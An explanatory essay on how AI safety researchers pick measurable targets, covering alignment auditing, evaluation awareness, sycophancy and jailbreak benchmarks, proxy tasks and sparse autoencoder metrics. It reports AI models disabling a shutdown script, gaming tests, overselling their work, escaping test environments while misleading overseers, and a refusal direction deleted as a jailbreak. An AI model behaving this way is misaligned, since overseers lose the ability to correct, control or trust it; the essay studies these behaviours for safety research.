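# Choosing measurable targets for AI safety research when no single metric exists

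## Why AI safety research often has no score

AI safety research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want and do not cause serious harm. A large part of it is called *alignment*, which loosely means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. Most of the work today concerns large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Companies then train these models further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on their own.

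AI safety researchers need a way to tell whether their work is succeeding. Much of machine learning uses a *metric*, a rule that turns the result of an experiment into a number. A project's *target* is the metric or set of metrics it tries to improve. Its *underlying goal* is what the target is meant to measure, which in safety research is some property such as honesty or acceptance of human oversight. Safety researchers can usually name their underlying goal, but they often have no metric that their colleagues would accept as a measure of it, partly because of the nature of the risk and partly because researchers disagree about what the work is for.

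### What a shared number does for a field

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Sam Marks, 2025) describes three fields in which researchers know what they are trying to improve. People who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the negative average log probability that the model assigned to each word that actually came next, so a model that gives every correct word a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. Engineers who make AI systems run efficiently measure throughput and latency, which are roughly how much work the system does in a given time and how long a user waits. People who develop algorithms for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, compare the average reward that their models reach in standard environments.

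Each of these numbers is a proxy for what researchers want. Architecture designers want networks that learn rich representations efficiently, and they use perplexity as a stand-in. Marks admits that one could cheat on such metrics, for instance by writing assumptions about the test environments into a learning algorithm. In practice this matters little. Researchers trust the metrics enough to treat improving them as the whole job, and no panel of senior researchers has to judge which improvements are real.

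Alignment looks different, as Marks shows with an invented conversation. Alice, an alignment researcher, tells Bob that she wants AI systems to behave robustly as their developers intend. Bob guesses that she prevents jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its own rules. Alice says that is related, though she would not call it alignment herself. Bob then asks whether she trains models out of *reward hacking* (raising a score by means that defeat its purpose, such as code that games its tests) and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). Alice says some colleagues do, but she sees these as test cases for a general solution. A method that fixed reward hacking but not sycophancy would be good, but she would need to know how it worked to judge whether it was progress on alignment. One could count something for each of Bob's suggestions, but it is hard to see what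 one would count for Alice's goal.

Marks lists four problems this causes. The field is hard to grow because nobody can explain the work clearly to newcomers, and the junior researchers who do join are unsure what to do. Nobody can say which major research directions are succeeding, so it remains a matter of opinion whether to put more effort into interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, or into debate, where AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The field then defers to a few senior people, who disagree with one another and have limited time to advise projects. Finally, researchers get little feedback midway through a project, since by Marks's account the main signal is how well people receive the finished paper.

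These are one practitioner's observations, offered without data, and some critics regard the same features as healthy in a young science. The difficulty of judging research bets seems the hardest problem to dismiss. If two groups both say their method makes models safer but share no scale, a funder can compare only their arguments. Marks proposes a score for tools that help uncover hidden flaws in a model, which covers one branch of alignment. The neighbouring field of AI *control* is already better off. Its researchers assume a model may be hostile and try to prevent it from doing damage, so they can define their goal as limiting damage in standard test settings.

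### Outcomes that nobody can safely observe

AI safety researchers often have no number to agree on, unlike the architecture designers. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Karnofsky, 2022), an early explanation for a general audience, compares AI safety with car safety. Manufacturers' crash tests give a fair idea of what a real crash would do, and test drives on quiet roads will probably reveal a faulty steering wheel. If a fault slips through, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky thinks most AI research works like this, including some safety work, such as the fairly straightforward task of testing a model for toxic language. The comparison fails for the risk that concerns him most, which is that very capable systems develop aims of their own and take control away from people.

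Researchers can't directly test whether an AI system would disempower people, because nobody can allow that to happen. Karnofsky names this difficulty after King Lear, who learned what his two flattering daughters thought of him only after he had given them his kingdom. Developers observe an AI system while they can still modify it or shut it down, and they have no clean way to test what it would do if they couldn't. Karnofsky also compares the problem to the Volkswagen case. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company's engines switched on their emissions controls only in the laboratory and released up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this because they could test cars under road conditions and could understand the device responsible. But nobody should test an AI system by giving it a real opportunity to disempower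 people, and its workings may be too opaque to understand.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in terms of feedback. To make a model more capable, developers train it, run it on a benchmark (a standard test with a published scoring method), adjust the training and repeat. The equivalent signal for alignment is whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, but researchers cannot safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and wait to see. They rely instead on stand-ins such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internals. The paper notes that physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light, until experiments forced them to give it up. With AI, an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anybody found the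 mistake.

Developers can learn from many failures after they happen. Marks mentions one recoverable case, in which OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model for sycophancy. The argument applies only to failures so large that there is no second attempt, but preventing those is a large part of why the field exists.

A second difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested than it does elsewhere. Suppose a developer changes its training method and then catches its models deceiving people less often. The models may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at working out when they would get caught. The number of recorded incidents would fall in all three cases. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and was thought to be unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping programme.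 Researchers now use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

At least one estimate of how much evaluation awareness distorts results is fairly reassuring. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) reports that Anthropic found and removed a training dataset that had made its Claude Opus 4.5 model much more aware of evaluations. The finished model was less aware and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that evaluation awareness has some effect, but a small one compared with the real improvement during 2025. He limits this guess to his own company's models.

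Karnofsky's third difficulty, that the systems most worth studying did not yet exist, is the most out of date. When he wrote in 2022, models were not capable enough to deceive and manipulate their supervisors in the way he feared, and it was not even certain that they could learn to if someone trained them for it. Safety research therefore resembled human medicine with only lab mice to experiment on. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that everyday models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they plainly have not, mostly on harder tasks. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, cite cases in which models under evaluation broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' live systems while misleading their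 overseers. Researchers now have such behaviour to study, and Karnofsky has changed his account accordingly. Rob Wiblin's introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with him describes safety work as once frustrating and low in feedback, and reports Karnofsky's view that this has completely reversed.

Having more to study still does not let researchers measure what they fear. Karnofsky's fourth worry was that methods that work on systems of roughly human ability may fail, without any visible sign, on far more capable systems. He compared the problem to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. In January 2026 Leike, who is optimistic about alignment, described the field as working "on easy mode" because researchers could still read and understand what their models produced. Once they cannot, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that they can neither look at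 nor fully trust.

### What people mean by "alignment"

Even with a perfect measuring tool, someone would have to decide what to measure. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) starts from the grammar of the word "alignment". Something is aligned with something else, and researchers differ on what both of those things are. The paper distinguishes three ideals.

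- **Task Reliability.** A system is aligned if it does what its developers want it to do. The thing to be aligned is behaviour that one can measure locally, such as following instructions or describing an image accurately.
- **Social Judiciousness.** A system is misaligned if, in the setting where people use it, its outputs create or worsen undesirable social trends. A recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as designed still fails if it leaves its users addicted or polarised.
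- **Takeover Avoidance.** A system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. The concern here is with future systems more capable than people, which might hide their aims until nobody could interfere.

One intervention can count as progress under one ideal and as a setback under another. Reducing hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence, makes a model better at its tasks and may also limit the spread of misinformation, which matters for Social Judiciousness. But someone worried about takeover may object to the reduction because it makes the model more competent. A model that is more accurate about facts may also understand its own situation better, and could use that understanding to evade oversight or deliberately underperform on tests. Anyone who built a single score for alignment would have to decide whether a fall in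 hallucinations should raise it, and some alignment researchers would disagree with either decision.

Jha and colleagues observe that it is usually easier to check that a system performs a fixed task well than to check that it avoids every way of going wrong. Task Reliability requires the first kind of check, while the other two ideals mostly require the second. This gives Task Reliability an advantage, whatever its importance, because it is the easiest to score.

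The paper gives no figures on how often the ideals conflict. It acknowledges that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several ideals at once, and it leaves to future experiments the question of how often reducing hallucination increases the capacity for scheming. It shows that conflict is possible and gives plausible cases, which is enough to make a universal alignment score doubtful but not to establish that most safety work advances one ideal at the expense of another. The paper also insists that the dispute is only partly about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must mostly think it unlikely, which is a disagreement about facts. The paper's modest practical advice is to use one name for the ideal and another for the proxy measured in an experiment, so that critics can attack the measurement without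 attacking the ideal.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and three kinds of research

In 2024, Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, a distinction that Bowkis and colleagues build on. A *crisp task* has clear criteria for success on which experts agree, such as proving a mathematical result. A *fuzzy task*, such as deciding what a research paper's findings imply, lacks such criteria. Tasks fall on a spectrum between the two, and a fuzzy task need not be difficult. People find it hard to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet they judge such pictures reliably. The fuzzy tasks that cause trouble in safety research are those on which people make systematic errors of judgement.

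Most projects include both crisp and fuzzy work. Writing the code that runs an honesty test is crisp, but the safety conclusion depends on working out what the result implies about a more capable model in a situation the test did not cover, which is very fuzzy.

The second distinction applies to whole areas of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorted research by how people evaluate it, to work out which alignment work they could safely hand to AI systems.

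In *number-go-up* research, the main question is whether a clear quantitative metric improved. The standard example is cross-entropy loss on internet text, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Some safety problems fit this approach, such as reducing how often a model hacks its rewards or agrees with whatever the user says. Another is improving *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which is how well a strong model performs after learning from a weaker model's answers.

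*Normal science* has no single number that must rise. Researchers ask whether the experiment was sound, what would explain the result and what to try next, and further data can prove them wrong. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this category. For example, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in broader ways. Baker and colleagues penalised a model for the bad intentions visible in its written reasoning, and found that this hid the reward hacking without removing it. Researchers could see that these results were important without a leaderboard. Carlsmith thinks this work is about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology, with the advantage that experiments on software run fast.

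That leaves *conceptual research*, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing, with no answer to check against later. Carlsmith's central example is philosophy. In alignment, he includes attempts to define agency formally, arguments about how training could produce a model with dangerous aims, and the safety cases a developer would use to justify releasing a system. He rates humanity's record at judging such work as fairly weak, because disagreements in these fields last so long. Research is conceptual in his sense if it can't be tested, regardless of the talent it takes. Relativity was a great conceptual achievement but doesn't qualify, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

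A problem can therefore change category before anyone solves it. As models improved, researchers could start running experiments on deceptive behaviour, which they could previously only argue about. This is in slight tension with Marks's complaint, because the lack of a number is not a serious handicap where experiments can still overturn a hypothesis. It causes the most difficulty in conceptual work and in comparing lines of research.

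### Where scores exist and where they do not

Leike lists several areas of safety research in which researchers have made progress measurable, including weak-to-strong generalisation and AI control. To measure the alignment of models that companies sell, he relies on automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the transcript. He calls this the best alignment metric available, but very imperfect.

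Resistance to jailbreaks has better tests than many safety problems do. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a standard test for it, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) specifies the whole procedure, from experimental design to grading, so that differences in testing are not mistaken for differences between systems. This precaution is reasonable because everyone in this area reports an attack success rate, but two groups can mean very different things by it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three models and graded the responses in several ways. One family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when the grader looked for keywords, but 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the answers against written instructions. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks.

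Sycophancy has an embarrassment of scores. The Pander Score of Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measures how far a model's stated support for a claim follows the user's apparent opinion. They took 349 factual propositions and generated 32 prompts about each, some sceptical and some credulous. Judge models (language models that grade text) then estimated the probability that each prompt and each response expressed. Call these v and c. For every proposition the team fitted a line,

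logit(c) = α + β · logit(v),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The slope β, averaged over propositions and multiplied by 100, is the score. A model at 0 does not budge, and at 20 its stated belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. In August 2026 the leading models ranged from roughly 0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, instead of asking about it, every model scored higher, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19.

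The ranking seems solid, but the size of the scores seems less reliable. Two AI models wrote the prompts, and in conversation every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. That is a large difference when the leading models' scores span 28 points.

Other sycophancy benchmarks measure different behaviors. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SYCON Bench, which measures how quickly a model gives way under sustained pressure during a conversation, and ELEPHANT, which measures excessive validation of the user's self-image. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses ELEPHANT and two other tests, one for agreement with users' opinions and one for abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. A model could do well on one test and badly on another. Still, someone with a new idea for reducing sycophancy can pick one of these tests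 and quickly find out whether the idea changes the score.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives the classic statement of the problem, from Christiano and colleagues (2021), which contrasts a "direct translator" with a "human simulator". The translator reports what the model internally represents, while the simulator reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The two give the same answer whenever the judge's conclusion is right. When it is wrong, the judge does not know this and so cannot give the translator a higher score for disagreeing. The obvious score requires an answer key, which nobody has in the cases where the problem matters most.

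Researchers have begun to get round this by planting the knowledge themselves. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. They scored each technique by whether it helped a second model guess the secret. Their public benchmark provides a real score, but only for secrets that the experimenters chose, and Finke and colleagues argue that existing test models of this general type fall short. A technique's success proves little if a few turns of prompting are enough to extract the secret. Training may also have destroyed the knowledge, in which case failure proves nothing about the technique. Naturally occurring cases are scarce, so Finke and colleagues put their effort into building a better test model.

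*MechELK* (2026) evaluates another elicitation method on three datasets with four metrics of its own, including the share of elicited answers that match the truth and the rate of false alarms. A success rate at guessing planted secrets and accuracy on trivia questions have no common scale, so a researcher with a new elicitation method could beat both scores and still not know whether the method would work on a model that is concealing information.

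## Turning a safety goal into a task that can be measured

Researchers can avoid a score that nobody can interpret by starting from the safety goal and working down to a measure, instead of adopting one because it already exists. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted in December 2025, describes a procedure for this. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks, meaning to explain more or less completely how they compute their answers, but it was disappointed with its progress and changed how it chooses projects.

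### From a worry to a task

The procedure comes down to five steps. Suppose the worry is that developers will misjudge how safe a future model is.

1. **State how the work could reduce risk.** Developers need to be able to evaluate how aligned a future model is.
2. **Pick an underlying goal on that path.** The team calls this a "North Star". Here it might be to stop models from acting differently when someone tests them.
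3. **Translate the goal into a proxy task on today's models.** Find a current model that behaves differently because it recognises a test, and try to suppress the difference.
4. **Try the simplest methods first.**
5. **Keep comparing the task with the goal**, and change the task when it stops tracking the goal.

Most of the risk is in the third step, because the goal concerns models that do not exist yet. Researchers can sometimes bring the task closer to the goal by adding conditions. For example, they can imitate the problem of interpreting a system smarter than its overseers by not reading the model's outputs themselves and showing them only to a weaker model. Sometimes no condition helps. The team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that might one day reason in vectors instead of words, but it finds the problem hard to study productively now because it is so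 unsure what those models will look like. In cases like this, it would usually rather wait.

Using proxy tasks assumes that today's models resemble the dangerous ones closely enough to be worth practising on. Someone who expects transformative AI to look nothing like a language model should give less weight to success on any proxy task. The Google DeepMind team accepts this, but argues that if transformative AI arrives soon, it will probably look fairly similar to current models. The objection applies to nearly all empirical safety research, so it gives little reason to choose experiments another way.

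### Would success change your mind?

The team's test of a proxy task is to ask, before starting, whether success would actually convince you that you had made progress on the underlying goal. If it wouldn't, you need a different task.

One safety goal is to identify hidden aims in powerful future systems. To study a measurable version of this problem, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who did not know what it was, tried to find it. This is a useful test because a technique's success is some evidence that it could also expose a goal nobody planted. The evidence is limited because the researchers received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were plainly suspicious, and some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate search for those documents. Google DeepMind's team doubts that such a search would work on a goal nobody planted.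 Success without those documents should be stronger evidence.

A test for lie detectors might use a model that always writes something like "I should lie now" before it lies. A detector can get a perfect score by recognising this admission, but it will then miss any model that deceives people strategically without admitting it. The task fails because a perfect score should barely change what anyone believes about catching deception.

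The test relies on researchers to predict their own beliefs, which is a weakness because they have an interest in the answer. It also covers only success. A task is also poor if no plausible result could count against it, so it seems sensible to ask what a failure would show as well.

### A cue that every example shares

One project that the DeepMind team supervised followed the procedure closely. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to improve *fine-tuning*, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Models learn whatever patterns help with the training examples, including some that developers don't want them to learn. Developers can usually fix this by changing the data, but some cues are unrealistic to remove. For instance, a very capable model might detect hints that it is in training, and developers may not be able to remove them all.

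The goal was to control what a model learns when a misleading cue has to stay in the training data. The proxy task was to train a model on data in which every example carried such a cue and, without changing the data, keep the model from learning it.

Both conditions are important. If even a few examples lacked the cue, a method could succeed by relying on them, and its success would be little evidence that it works when every example contains the cue. If the researchers could edit the data, they could delete the cue, which the underlying goal rules out.

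The pair kept the task fixed while changing nearly everything else. They tried several candidate datasets, and several of their methods failed, such as removing the part of each training update that pointed towards the unwanted concept. They succeeded by finding the directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concepts and blanking out the activity along them. This could prevent emergent misalignment, the effect that Betley and colleagues had found with insecure code.

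This result passes the test because the method did something that cleaning the data could not. But the researchers had set the task and knew roughly what they wanted to suppress. A future model's suspicion that it is in training might be much harder to locate.

### One aim, several tasks

A single aim can lead to tasks of quite different quality. For example, Google DeepMind's team derives at least two underlying goals from the aim of catching a scheming model, which is one that pursues its own objectives while pretending to cooperate.

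For identifying hidden aims, the natural proxy task is finding a goal planted in a model, as in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. As with planted secrets, researchers can score how well a technique works, but its success might depend on quirks of how the model's makers planted the goal.

If the goal is to detect deception, the proxy task might be to recognise lies that models tell in ordinary use, for example when a user asks whether the model faked its tests. These cases are natural, but they come without reliable labels. Researchers must first collect examples and then show that they are deception and not, say, confusion. Until then, a detector's measured accuracy only shows how well it reproduces doubtful labels. The team wants more measurement, but says it would be reasonable not to study lie detection until better examples turn up.

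### The simplest method first

Once they have a task, the team's researchers start with the quickest methods. They may change the prompt, read the *chain of thought* (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), or write the first words of an answer and see how the model continues it. Two other quick methods use the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that learns to detect some property from the activations, and *steering* adds a vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction.

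The team's investigation of shutdown resistance shows why this order makes sense. A model solved maths problems in a computer terminal and ran a command to get each new one. It learned that the command would at some point shut it down before it had finished. The terminal also contained the shutdown script, and models sometimes disabled it, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The underlying goal was to find out whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is misaligned.

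Gemini 2.5 Pro was too large for the researchers to apply the more elaborate techniques easily, so they read its chain of thought. The model seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. The researchers then changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute precedence. Gemini complied every time, and they ended the investigation.

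The explanation does not cover every model. In follow-up work, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted under the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team could not investigate these models because they are closed.

Starting with simple methods is partly about speed, but it also helps show whether a complicated one is needed. If rewording a prompt would have worked just as well as a complicated technique, the technique's success is no evidence that anyone needs it. Google DeepMind's researchers welcome complex methods once someone has tried the standard ones on a well-motivated task and found them inadequate. They also point out that "simple" depends on what a team already has, since an elaborate tool can be the quick option for a team that has already built it. They learned much of this from a technique they had worked on for most of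 a year.

### Sparse autoencoders and the number that kept improving

Activations are hard to read because each number in them usually helps represent many concepts at once. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network trained to separate these concepts. It converts the list of activations x into a much longer list h, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ of x from h. Researchers call the entries of h *latents* and hope that each will represent one concept that a person can understand.

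Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the quantity that a basic SAE learns to minimise as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term adds up the sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the weight of this second term relative to the reconstruction error. Researchers usually report *sparsity* as the number of nonzero latents, written L0.

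They can also measure reconstruction by its effect on the language model. If H is the model's usual prediction loss, H\* its loss when x̂ replaces x, and H₀ its loss when zeros replace x, the share of the loss recovered is

(H\* − H₀) / (H − H₀).

With losses of 2, 2.4 and 10, for example, the SAE recovers 95%.

These measures were attractive because researchers could compute how well an SAE reconstructs x at a given L0 even though nobody knows which concepts a language model actually uses. Researchers then proposed a series of new designs and mostly judged them by whether they reconstructed x better at the same sparsity, so the work looked like research that advances by improving a metric.

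The Google DeepMind team could not say what a lower but nonzero reconstruction error implied about what SAEs could do. It notes that perfect reconstruction would have been fantastic but was never realistic. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says of this period, "I honestly don't think I learned that much in the first half of 2024."

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent and still explain nothing. It could have a separate latent for each possible activation, like a dictionary with an entry for every sentence.

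Sparsity can also distort the concepts. Suppose one latent stands for words that begin with S. If a more specific latent already fires on some of those words, the SAE can activate fewer latents by leaving the general one off. The general latent may then fire on 95% of words beginning with S and miss the rest for no apparent reason. This problem is called feature absorption.

Later experiments measured how far the score could mislead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports tests of four leading designs on synthetic data with known true features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on real models and found that the Matryoshka SAE design did slightly worse than its rivals on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity, but much better at separating independent concepts.

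### What happened on real tasks

The DeepMind team eventually moved from measuring how well SAEs reconstructed activations to testing what they could do. In 2025, team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised by jailbreaks, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets with jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen. They predicted that a classifier built on a few meaningful SAE latents would handle the new prompts better than a linear probe, because it would be less able to pick up accidental patterns.

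The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts, and retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE reconstruction x̂ in place of the original activation x. With the original SAEs, this lowered AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones, so the SAEs seem to have lost information that mattered most on new kinds of prompt.

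A single task could have been a bad match for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets, with tasks from spotting front-page headlines to recognising basketball players' names. The study tested whether adding SAE probes would improve results for a hypothetical practitioner who tries five ordinary classification methods and picks the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse on average. SAE probes gave no overall benefit when data were scarce or imbalanced, and the ordinary probe also did better in a direct comparison on mislabelled data.

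Their figures also show how much the result depends on the baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token of a prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one) beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, letting the SAE probes use the whole prompt raised their win rate to 19.6%. The rate fell to 8.7% once the researchers also gave the baseline a good way to use the whole prompt. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same group recalls being repeatedly misled by promising results until they looked hard for a strong baseline.

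Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs from about two years of work. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reconstruction had improved over the same period, so this is fairly direct evidence that the field had been optimizing the wrong metric, at least for probing.

*Unlearning* means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found latents that fired often on text related to bioweapons and rarely on Wikipedia, and forced them to negative values whenever they fired. The model lost much of its hazardous knowledge, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU, an existing method that retrains the model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous text.

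Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) then changed when the intervention applied, in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. They scored each method by multiplying the share of general knowledge it kept by the share of hazardous knowledge it removed, with both corrected for guessing. Their best SAE method scored 0.8226 and RMU scored 0.8065. But the SAE method kept only 88% of the general knowledge, while RMU kept all of it, so which method is better depends on whether one accepts the formula.

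*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer result. Its method measures how much of a prompt activates the dangerous latents and intervenes only if that share passes a threshold. On hazardous biology questions that the original model always answered correctly, the method cut accuracy to 29.64%, compared with 50.00% for RMU and 59.22% for the approach of Farrell and colleagues. Guessing would give 25%. All three methods preserved about 99% of the model's accuracy on unrelated questions.

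The early failure at unlearning was therefore stronger evidence against one way of using SAEs than against SAEs themselves. This limits what researchers can learn from a proxy task. Smith and colleagues admit that they found it unexpectedly hard to decide how much any single result should change their views, and that nobody can easily tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. Still, the task was useful because it exposed a weakness that the reconstruction score had not shown and gave later researchers something worthwhile to improve.

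Based on the overall pattern of results, the DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority and turned to other problems, such as interpreting models that reason at length. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases in which they beat simpler methods. The team kept SAEs as a tool, and advised people still developing them to spend much less effort on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity and more on finding out what limits SAEs in practice.

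Measures based on practical tasks still need to be checked. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six quality tests in the SAEBench suite. Two of them, which measure how well an SAE isolates concepts, could give worse scores the longer an SAE trained. The most reliable test was adapted from the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, but even it did not reliably distinguish variants of one design.

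### The case for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that the negative results all come from probing, steering and unlearning, tasks in which the researcher already knows which concept matters and wants to act on it. There are many good ways to do that, and an SAE starts at a disadvantage because x̂ contains less information than x. They argue that SAEs do better when the researcher is trying to find unknown concepts, such as those that predict whether readers will click on a headline, or those a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

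While preparing their study of harmful intent, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind noticed that one of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They fixed the data, which also helped the linear probes that then beat the SAEs. The team also lists discoveries made with SAEs or closely related methods, including a model's hidden goal, signs of planning ahead, and latents that indicate whether a model knows anything about the person or thing under discussion.

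The distinction between known and unknown concepts is plausible, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing the results, and their evidence that SAEs help discover unknown concepts comes mainly from two studies. Simpler methods can also make discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find that, in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then found the same flaw by running an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking what activated it most strongly. They acknowledge that SAEs have a theoretical advantage because they can separate several patterns, while a classifier reveals only the most relevant one.

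Discovery can have its own proxy task. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI investigator looks for hidden behaviours in test models and may get extra tools, such as SAEs. The experimenters run it 16 times for each combination of model and tool set, so they can compare how often it succeeds with each set of tools.

### Testing an explanation

Google DeepMind tests hypotheses about what is going on inside a model by using them to predict what an intervention will do. For example, if Gemini resisted shutdown because its instructions conflicted, then removing the conflict should end the resistance, and it did. Similarly, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then deleting that direction should make the model comply. Researchers including members of the Google DeepMind team tried deleting it, which worked as a jailbreak.

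The prediction should be about behaviour that someone with no interest in interpretability could observe. Finding a latent that is "causally meaningful" and appears to represent awareness of being tested is weak evidence, in the team's view. The evidence is better if steering with a vector made from prompts about testing changes how often the model uses blackmail.

A successful prediction is weak evidence if it was too easy to satisfy. The latents for familiar people and things suggested that a model uses them to decide whether it can answer a question. Steering with them made models invent facts about things they did not know, or say "I don't know" to simple questions. But many vectors can interfere with "I don't know", so a researcher who searched for one directly would learn little by finding it. The team thought its result was meaningful because it had found the latents through a search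 that did not involve refusing to answer.

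## Whether to fix the target first or explore first

Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study why models invent facts when they found, by chance, the latents for familiar people and things. They then looked for a behaviour that the latents should control, and testing this made their result convincing. Casademunt and Juang instead started their fine-tuning project from a proxy task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which supervised both projects, calls the first exploratory and the second focused.

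An early target gives researchers feedback from the first week. It also commits them to a guess about what matters, at the point when they know least about the subject.

### Ngo and Marks on early targets

Marks wants to set a target in advance for a whole branch of alignment. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, he proposes that people who build tools for finding hidden flaws in models should judge a tool by how much it raises an AI auditor's success rate on a standard set of test models. He admits that this only describes the form a metric should take, because the field still has too few good test models.

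The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron. He cites the historian Thomas Kuhn's distinction between scientific revolutions and the ordinary work between them. Revolutions introduce new concepts, which Ngo thinks can't be compared with the old ones on a numerical scale. He adds that alignment is a serious problem partly because machine learning has pursued better scores without trying to explain how artificial minds work, and that alignment researchers who do the same neglect the explanation they should be providing.

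Ngo's main argument is that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to specify beforehand which problems it should solve. Biologists before Darwin could list what they didn't understand, and Ngo thinks researchers should keep such lists. But predicting which items evolution would explain was about as hard as coming up with the theory of evolution.

He also holds that bad metrics are worse than none, because they lead people astray. He wants junior researchers to see their job as understanding misalignment better than anyone else, and expects any proxy someone hands them to be bad. So he regards the four problems on Marks's list as signs of health. He thinks newcomers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and that people should disagree about research bets and learn to judge them for themselves. Nor do researchers need to wait for a paper's reception to find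 out how a project is going, since experiments give them constant feedback.

The history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supports Ngo's view of bad metrics. His confidence in feedback from experiments is harder to accept, because alignment researchers cannot safely observe the failures they fear most. A researcher's private judgement is also hard to check if results are hard to verify.

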